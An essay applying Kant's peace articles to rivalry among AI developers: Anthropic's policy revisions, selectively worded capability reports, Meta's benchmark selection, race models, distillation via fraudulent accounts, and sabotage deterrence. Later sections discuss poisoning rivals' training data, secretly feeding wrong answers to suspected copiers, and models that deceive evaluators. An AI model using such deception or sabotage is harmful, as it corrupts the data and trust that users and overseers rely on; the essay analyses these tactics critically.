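Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *The MisAnthropic Statement* goes further and accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The institute published similar criticism on 18 November in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless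 race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Anthropic published the 2026 revision of its policy, explained the main change in the introduction and kept the old versions online, so saying it made the change "quietly" is mostly unfair. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also keeps the original wording of smaller goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so readers can compare what the company first said with what it did.

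Announcing a revision openly does not show that it was justified, though. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. It had announced the change and given reasons, mainly that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. The reasons may have been good, but others have little security from a promise that can be narrowed shortly before it takes effect.

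It is harder to say whether removing the commitment to pause broke a promise, partly because Anthropic made no treaty with anybody. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974. It held that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests by publicly saying it would, although it had made no agreement with the states that sued it. The International Law Commission later listed what to consider when a state revokes such a declaration: any terms in it about revocation, how much others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

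These principles do not apply to companies, but they are a sensible way to think about the dispute. The policy's terms favour Anthropic, since GovAI notes that the first version already committed the company to updating it regularly. Reliance counts against the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and some may well have been thinking of the commitment to pause. As for circumstances, competition had certainly grown since 2023, but by the company's own account the situation that would make pausing alone harmful had not arisen.

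Anthropic seems to have withdrawn openly from a commitment that it had described too strongly, given its freedom to revise it. Nothing public shows that it intended to withdraw in 2023, so there is no good case that it had a secret reservation. But a promise that its maker may revise for any reason is close to what contract lawyers call an illusory promise. If Anthropic wanted people to rely on the pause, it should have made the commitment harder to remove. Under the present policy, the chief executive and another officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

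Defenders of the revision can say that a pledge nobody would keep is worse than none. Legislators might not act on a danger because they think a company has already promised to deal with it, and employees might stay at the company because of a safeguard that will never be used. Once Anthropic had decided not to pause alone, it owed these people the truth. This is a good reason to announce the decision, but it doesn't justify the decision itself.

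Critics are right that later promises are less credible. A rival reading Appendix A has to ask whether Anthropic would abandon it at the first expensive delay. But the rival can still have some confidence that Anthropic will say so when it changes a policy. Openly withdrawing a policy damages confidence that a company will keep its policies, but may not damage confidence that it is telling the truth about the ones it has now. A quiet lapse damages both once it is discovered.

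### Why an honest clause can still feed a race

A clause of the form "we will keep this safeguard unless rivals drop it" normally passes the publicity test, because announcing it does not defeat its purpose. The announcement may even deter rivals from dropping the safeguard. But the result depends on how one states the maxim. If a developer's real policy were to win trust with a promise it expected never to be bound by, announcing that policy would defeat it. The signatories of the critical statement suspect Anthropic of something like this, but one cannot tell from Anthropic's published wording whether they are right.

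Passing the test also proves little, because a leading developer, like Kant's powerful ruler, can often announce its plans without anyone being able to stop it. And honest clauses can collapse through honest mistakes. Suppose five developers each keep a safeguard unless a rival drops it, and each has a 2% chance per month of wrongly concluding that one has. The chance that nobody makes this mistake within a year is

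0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%.

With only two developers, it would be about 62%. If one of the five developers drops the safeguard because it wrongly believes a rival has, the other four then have a rival that really has dropped it, and their clauses allow them to do the same without any error on their part.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival would limit the damage. Two developers cannot both be more protective than each other, so if both had this rule, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely. If the rival has no such rule, OpenAI only has to be slightly more protective than the rival, however low the rival's safeguards are.

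Kant's second, affirmative principle of publicity helps to separate better conditions from worse ones. It holds that a maxim that *needs* publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. An offer to hold back if others do needs publicity, because a rival cannot respond to an offer it has never heard. A clause that merely frees a developer to keep up with a careless rival would work just as well if it were kept secret.

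Even a public offer may achieve nothing if everybody waits. Two developers that each promise to match the other's safeguards both keep their word whether both have strong safeguards or neither does. These are the two stable outcomes of the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. Conditional promises don't determine which one occurs, so one developer has to adopt strong safeguards first, without a guarantee that the other will follow.

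Amodei thinks a company can get competitors to adopt a responsible practice by adopting it first. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", recruits and customers reward the company, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His recent example is the company's unilateral decision to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's. The White House Accord later recommended similar steps to the industry.

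But a company gives up much less by accepting evaluators than by delaying. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept evaluators even if no other company does, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If its main rivals take the same position, none of them will slow down, even if all are honest about their conditions.

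## Honesty about capabilities and risks

A developer whose restraint depends on its rivals has to know what they are doing. It learns most of this from the rivals' own safety reports, benchmark scores and interviews. AI companies therefore have more chances to spread false news than to use any other means Kant forbids in section 57.

### What the ban on false news covers

Kant forbids a state at war to employ its subjects as agents who spread false news, because false news destroys the confidence a lasting peace needs. A developer would do something similar if it paid influencers to spread a rumour that a rival's model leaks customers' data. The ban does not literally cover a developer that signs a false safety report about its own model, since no such agents are involved, but Kant's reason applies even more strongly to that report. People expect rumours in a conflict and discount them, whereas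 a safety report is useless unless others can believe it.

By contrast, Kant's theory of rights leaves people free to say untrue things, which others may believe or not. Kant concedes in a footnote that the line is thin, because a reputation for saying untrue things is very close to being called a liar. A plausible place to draw the line is where the speaker invites others to rely on what he says. A developer that declares a test result under a safety pact invites that reliance, unlike one that boasts its model is the smartest in the world. Declaring a false result resembles Kant's own example of a lie that violates a right, which is falsely claiming that a contract exists.

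Neither article 6 nor section 57 requires disclosure, since both only list acts to avoid. Kant even recommends some discretion in the essay's "secret article". He wants rulers to let philosophers speak freely about war and peace, and to take their advice without admitting it, because asking subjects for instruction might look undignified.

Kant also says in the *Doctrine of Right* that nobody can be bound to more than he can bind others to in return. So a developer that publishes nothing cannot fairly demand that its rival disclose its training methods. The public has a better claim to hear about dangers, because it would suffer from them, but a company can usually describe a danger without explaining how it trains its models.

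### False statements, selection, redaction and silence

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its model would help make a biological weapon, and the model gives dangerous help in two of them. If the developer reports that the model passed all ten, it makes a false statement. If it publishes only the eight good results and calls them "our biological safety tests", it misleads readers. It could also publish the eight and say that it is withholding the other two, or publish nothing.

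The reasoning behind the invented pact on safety tests implies that a practice damages trust only if dishonest parties engage in it more often than honest ones do. Selective reporting meets this condition, and it is harder to catch than a false statement because an auditor who checks each published sentence against the records will find that they are all true. Developers who wanted to rely on each other's results would have to agree in advance which tests to report, so that leaving out a result would breach the agreement.

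An announced redaction is much less damaging, because readers know that something is missing and can allow for it. Honest companies also have reasons to redact, such as withholding details that would help people misuse a model. The reason should apply to good results too. A company that cites trade secrets only when a test goes badly is again selecting which results to publish.

Silence is harder to judge. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods with no downside, buyers will assume the worst of those who stay silent. The best sellers disclose, then the next best do so to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down. Among AI developers this process stops early because disclosure can help competitors and attackers, so even a developer with excellent results may keep quiet. But silence can mislead people who have come to rely on a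 developer's disclosures. If a developer has published every dangerous result for three years, readers will take a report that lists none to mean that it found none.

### Anthropic's factor of two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

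METR, which had access to the private version, judged that the public report understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also requires a doubling, though of the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review of a heavily redacted report only once the company concludes that a model has crossed that threshold.

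The public sentence was probably true as a statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because it left out how close the guess was to the line and how uncertain the company was about it. Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the omission, since a rival learns nothing about training models from the words "it seems plausible". However, Anthropic gave METR the document that made the criticism possible, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low.

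The same report also contained facts that a company interested only in its image might have left out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic revealed an unreleased model that appeared stronger than its best public one, and raised its estimate of one major risk from "very low" to "low".

METR published a fuller assessment on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

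The uncertainty is large, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.8. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore still have been literally true in October, though a rival would have learned little from it.

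Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where the redactions mattered, but not what they covered. Brinsa reports that METR thought this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

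This redaction was announced and had a plausible reason, and it does not amount to false news. It leaves readers relying on METR's word rather than Anthropic's. That helps if the evaluator is independent and free to publish bad news, but the terms of review have varied. For a smaller review in October, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

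A company's power to veto reviews matters even if the company never uses it. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and a company silently blocks four fifths of those. Only one in six published reviews will then be critical, even though every published word is honest. There is some evidence that Anthropic does not use its veto this way. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

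In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. The public's representatives could then see the evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed

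Google DeepMind seemed to give two different answers to the question Anthropic had struggled with. In October, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The finding comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

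On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that it also contributed to a faster launch schedule.

Both statements can be true. AI can be a major source of progress without making progress faster if other sources are contributing less. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year from ideas that people had and tested themselves. People have already used the easy ideas, so theirs now add only 6 points a year, and AI adds another 4. AI is then a major factor, but the rate is still 10 points a year. AI might also have shortened the time from a finished model to a product launch, which a capability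 index would not measure. Or the speed-up might have begun after the October report.

However, the timing explanation doesn't work for Gemini 4 Argon itself. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists Argon, released on 13 October, among the four models whose rapid succession Kavukcuoglu linked to self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu's account conflicts with the report if he meant that AI's help explains why Argon scored above the earlier trend, which the report attributed to other causes, but not if he meant only that AI helped with the work. Google could settle this by publishing its index for the months since October and its estimate of how the models would have scored without AI assistance.

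Vague statements like these can do harm even if nobody intends to deceive. A rival that believes the October report may think it has time for careful testing, while one that has read only the interview may think Google is extending its lead.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from the record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Publishing a whole series leaves less room for selective reporting than publishing a single number, because outsiders can fit their own trends to it. But they can't repeat the measurement without the code, and OpenAI chose which text to use.

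The companies' figures can't be compared directly because Anthropic's factor of two, Google's steady index and OpenAI's sevenfold change measure different things over different periods. Developers who agreed to slow down "when progress doubles" would first need a common measure. Without one, each could honestly report that it had not reached the limit.

### Meta's two Mavericks

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation that Meta had not released. When LMArena tested the model that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

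Meta had mentioned the "experimental chat version" in its announcement, so it could say it had told the truth. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. LMArena also tightened its own rules. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on benchmark test questions.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the study. Testing many variants is ordinary product development, but publishing only the best score exaggerates the winning model's ability. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, or 20 points if the standard deviation is 10.

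Meta's disclosure was too weak to prevent the misunderstanding. A useful disclosure of a selected result includes the number of attempts and whether readers can obtain the tested model. Without those facts, even readers who notice the word "experimental" cannot tell how much to discount the score.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

So far it may seem that more honesty and more disclosure are always better. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a model in which disclosure can do harm. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model works as follows:

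1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters a great deal compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down.
4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

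The simplest case has two teams and *e* = 1, so that each regards losing as no better than a disaster. How much safety they choose in equilibrium depends on what they know. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose *μ*/2, or 1 if that is smaller. If each knows only its own, it chooses *c*/2, again up to 1. If both know everything, the weaker team gives up all safety, because it has nothing to lose. The leader can then afford only as much safety as its lead, *c*₁ − *c*₂. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

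| Importance of skill (*μ*) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The last two columns matter most for disclosure because a developer usually has a fair idea of its own capability. Learning the rival's capability doesn't change the risk in the first row, but raises it by about a quarter in the second and almost triples it in the third.

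The averages combine cases where disclosure raises the risk with cases where it lowers it. Suppose *μ* is 2 and the teams have capabilities of 2 and 1.9. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses full safety and there is no disaster. If both know how close they are, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk of disaster is 90%. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1. Without disclosure, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk. With disclosure, it learns that it is far ahead and chooses full safety.

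Kant's remark that the size of a hoard of money is hard to discover implies that ignorance of a rival's strength can keep the peace. This is a serious objection to full disclosure in late 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI have been tied at the top of a leading index.

The model also gives a reason to think Anthropic's redactions may protect the wrong thing. The company hid details that could help others go faster, but let METR publish the estimate of Anthropic's speed. In the model, knowing a rival's position makes a close race more dangerous. But hiding the estimate would have kept a warning from the public, and publishing the redacted details might have made the race closer.

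Later models qualify the result. In the original model, the team with any lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome, so a small lead may not be enough to win. They find that information about rivals raises the risk when it reveals a close race and lowers it when it reveals a wide gap. Races also tend to be more dangerous when small leads are decisive.

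Armstrong's teams also cannot make agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study parties that can commit to revealing private information only if others meet certain conditions. They show that such commitments can make efficient cooperation possible where private information would otherwise prevent it. For AI developers, this might mean giving capability figures to a neutral auditor, who releases them only when every member of a pact has submitted its own figures and accepted a limit.

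The race model concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it does not justify hiding a dangerous flaw or a failed safety test. A developer could decline to say how strong its next model will be and still warn others that a common training method makes models deceive their evaluators.

### Why the model does not support lying

In the model, a lie sometimes makes a race even safer than ignorance does. Take two teams with capabilities of 1 and 0.9, with *μ* still at 2. The leader chooses a safety of 0.1 if both teams know each other's capabilities, and 0.5 if each knows only its own. Now suppose the leader claims to have no capability, and the other team believes it. That team thinks it is 0.9 ahead and chooses a safety of 0.9, which leaves it with a score of 0. The leader can then choose a safety just below 1 and still win, so the risk of disaster almost vanishes.

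But every team would gain by understating its capability in this way, and every team can work this out, so rivals would ignore such claims. Each team would again act only on what it knew about itself. Silence works even if everybody knows that every team is silent, but the lie works only as long as most other teams tell the truth, and it would fail if the liar announced its policy.

A developer that lied would also lose the ability to reassure its rivals. If it really were far behind, or had stopped training a dangerous model, it would want them to believe this and slow down, but they would have no reason to believe it. A developer that stays silent about its capabilities keeps its credibility for when it does speak.

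Companies have more reason to exaggerate their capabilities than to understate them, because customers and investors pay for capability. Exaggeration is also more dangerous in the model. Suppose the leader has a capability of 2 and the other team has 0.5. If the leader knows this, it can take full precautions. If the weaker team convinces it that the gap is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk rises from 0 to 90%. An inflated benchmark score may therefore endanger people other than the company's customers.

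Kant's prohibitions allow a developer that wants to avoid intensifying a race to withhold forecasts, keep its unreleased models' scores private, or share those scores only with an evaluator. The law is stricter about what the developer owes a regulator.

### What the law forbids

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

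The word "misleading" covers selective reporting as well as false statements. Developers may still redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. This is close to what Kant's reasoning suggests.

The Act covers less than a rival might want. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an inflated coding score would not normally be covered. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in every 18 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

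The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response. The ban on incomplete answers goes further than anything in section 57, because a company can break the law by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so competitors cannot read the answers.

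American securities law distinguishes silence from selective disclosure. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main rule against securities fraud, though they can sue over a half-truth. The Court compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Under a stricter rule for prospectuses, leaving out a required fact can itself create liability. Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that it had met its threshold therefore carried more legal risk than an ordinary post on its website would have.

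The Lanham Act, a federal statute, lets a developer sue a competitor for false advertising if the competitor misrepresents its product and the developer loses business as a result. A false test result sent privately to the other members of a safety pact is not advertising, so a developer that received one would have to sue for fraud or breach of contract instead. To prove fraud, the developer would have to show that it relied on the result and that the sender knew the result was false or did not care whether it was true.

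## Espionage, sabotage and turning a rival's staff

A developer that doubts its rivals' reports can try to find out the truth secretly or slow the rivals down. Kant forbids several ways of doing this: using spies in section 57, inciting treason in article 6, and using poisoners or assassins in both. All of these except the use of assassins have counterparts in ordinary business, although each likeness is imperfect.

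### Spies and copied models

Stealing model weights or training methods is the most obvious parallel to spying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The main accusations of 2026, however, concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model through accounts opened under false pretences.

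In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI and Google also said they had suffered distillation attacks, and Google put one of them at 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

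The accusations grew during the year. In April a White House memo blamed "industrial-scale campaigns" on foreign entities, mainly in China. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Chen and Zhang for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories in all and put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

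That month the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

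China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's view that distillation is a common and neutral practice, that some American firms have distilled Chinese models, and that Washington is applying a double standard. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports a similar answer from the foreign ministry.

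The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The commerce ministry defended distillation, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate, but did not mention false accounts. Anthropic says it identified the culprits with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. The company also has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls on chips and argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for them. The advisory makes the accusations more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data.

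If the accusations are true, the copying resembles spying in that the companies used false identities to get something its owner would have refused them. But Claude's ordinary answers are for sale to the public, so copying them is more like breaking a seller's rules. Anthropic also says that several laboratories tried to extract Claude's reasoning, which it withholds from customers, and that would be closer to stealing a secret.

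The copying also did not require a traitor inside Anthropic. Kant objected to spying partly because it exploits other people's dishonour and encourages it to continue. Staff who open false accounts act dishonestly on orders, much as a spy does, but they abuse a seller's trust in its customers, which is different from the trust that rivals would need for a safety pact. A company that had done this for a long time would still find it hard to persuade Anthropic that its safety declarations were true.

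Anthropic's most troubling accusation is that over ten days Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Some requests contained sensitive information. These customers are outside the rivalry, so they would have a complaint even if Anthropic had previously copied Moonshot's models in the same way.

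The theft also invites retaliation. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood called the methods of Chinese companies and state agents "inherently escalatory". China's threat of countermeasures suggests that the accusations can also escalate the conflict, whether or not they are accurate.

### Poisoners and corrupted data

A poisoner puts something harmful where the victim expects something wholesome. The nearest equivalent among developers is corrupting data that a rival will probably use for training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes this among the ways one state might sabotage another's AI project.

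Corrupting a rival's training data is most like literal poisoning when the data is public. A developer that planted corrupted material on the open web could not control who used it, just as someone who poisons a well cannot control who drinks. Universities, hospitals and honest competitors might train on the same data. However, a model that only fails to learn hurts nobody physically. The result is worse if the model seems to work and goes wrong only after people depend on it.

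Sabotage is easier to excuse if only a thief would ever find the corrupted data. Gus Weiss, who served on President Reagan's National Security Council, later wrote that in the early 1980s the CIA let Soviet technology thieves obtain deliberately flawed chips and designs. The thieves had no right to working ones, but Weiss also wrote that defective plans had disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, where the workers had stolen nothing.

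Anthropic faces a milder version of this choice. It says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's answers less useful for illicit copying without making them worse for legitimate customers. Refusing a request or withholding the model's reasoning deceives nobody. Secretly giving suspected copiers wrong answers would be a lie. Korsgaard's argument may permit it, though, because a copier using a false account thinks his own deception is working.

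Mistaken suspicion is a serious problem here. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector flags 95 of them along with 1% of the honest accounts, it will flag 99 honest accounts. More than half of the people who receive wrong answers will then be ordinary customers, some of whom may be asking about medicines.

### Inciting treason, hiring and whistleblowing

A developer comes close to inciting treason when it bribes a rival's engineer to stay in her job and pass on secrets, or to spoil a training run. Every company has to trust some of its staff to build a model, and the bribe exploits that trust. An employee owes her company much less than a citizen owes a state, though. She has usually agreed to keep its secrets and do her job honestly, but not to remain loyal if she leaves.

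Openly hiring a rival's staff is different from turning them. Kant held that even a state's subjects have a right to emigrate, because the state does not own them. California law goes further for employees, voiding most agreements not to join a competitor. A developer may lose its best researchers to a rival's higher salaries and have no grounds for complaint.

Kant's publicity test distinguishes fairly well between hiring a rival's staff and paying them to spy. A developer can advertise that it will double the pay of any engineer who leaves a competitor, but it cannot advertise that it pays engineers to stay there and copy files, because the competitor would start looking for them.

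Hiring can also be a cover for theft. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files before he left Google's self-driving car project in 2016, and Uber soon bought his new company. Waymo, which had taken over the Google project, sued Uber and settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski had a right to leave for a competitor but not to take the files, and he later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

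Whistleblowers also break confidences, but they do so to expose wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an American official to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who tells a regulator that her employer faked a safety test therefore acts quite differently from one who sells the same fact to a competitor. The competitor might keep it secret and use it to plan a product launch, which would leave the public no safer.

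Paying people to inform on their employer does not necessarily amount to inciting treason. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays some informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. A harder case is a developer that pays the legal costs of a rival's whistleblower. The developer may only want to harm the rival, but the payment seems acceptable if the developer makes it openly, receives no secrets and does not tell the whistleblower what to say.

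### Article 5 and a rival's internal affairs

Article 5 forbids a larger intrusion, the use of force to interfere in how another state governs itself. Kant considers whether a state could authorise such interference by governing itself so badly that it offends other peoples. He answers that the evils it has brought on itself should serve other peoples as a warning, and that one free person's bad example does not violate another's rights.

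Kant's exception for civil war lets outsiders intervene only once a state has split in two, because, he argues, it then has no constitution left to interfere with. The exception is easy to abuse, because outsiders decide for themselves when a state has split and may have helped to split it.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 somewhat resembled a divided state. The board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and to some extent its competitor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Article 5's exception for civil war would not have applied, because there was no anarchy; courts could have settled a dispute over who controlled the company. But article 5 would not have condemned Microsoft anyway, because it used no force and made its offer openly. Breaking into the directors' messages to blackmail them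 would have been much closer to what Kant forbids.

Article 5 rules out sabotaging a developer merely because it is badly run, for example because its board ignores its safety team. But a laboratory about to lose control of a dangerous system threatens people outside the company, and Kant's argument that a bad example can serve as a warning is not an adequate answer to them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

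Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published their strategy. They propose that states should deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

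1. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate all others. If it lost control, it would endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.
3. They are able to, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.
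4. A state that expects rivals to disable its project has little reason to attempt it.
5. The resulting stalemate delays superintelligence, without long negotiations over a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their ladder of escalation begins with spying and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. They want states to make the ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities and AI chips kept from terrorists and rogue states. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope the threat of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections.

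Other writers doubt that the standoff would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that it may arise by default, but says it would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether that ability will last. If projects become highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the standoff would depend on the threat of a missile attack, which the paper regards as a dangerously unstable situation.

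An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects more broadly to nuclear-style deterrence. It argues that being first to build AI as capable as people would give a state such a large advantage that it would launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop its rival from going first.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged project costs it 10. If *q* is the probability of sabotage, the state gains nothing by trying when

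100(1 − *q*) − 10*q* < 0, that is, when *q* is above about 0.909.

One rival that would detect and stop the project 70% of the time is not enough. Two such rivals, acting independently, would stop it 91% of the time, which is just enough. But adding rivals also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each has a 5% chance per year of attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack per year is about 10% with two rivals and 19% with four.

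The state would be easier to deter if it feared losing control of its own system, because it would value success less. It would be harder to deter if it expected a rival to win the race otherwise, as the Lowy Institute's essay assumes.

The threat may also discourage honesty. A foreign government might take Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated research as a warning. If a truthful report can provoke an attack, developers have a reason not to publish it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect instead that states will open their projects to inspection to show that the projects are harmless. A state will do this only if it believes that inspection will prevent an attack and not merely help its rivals choose targets.

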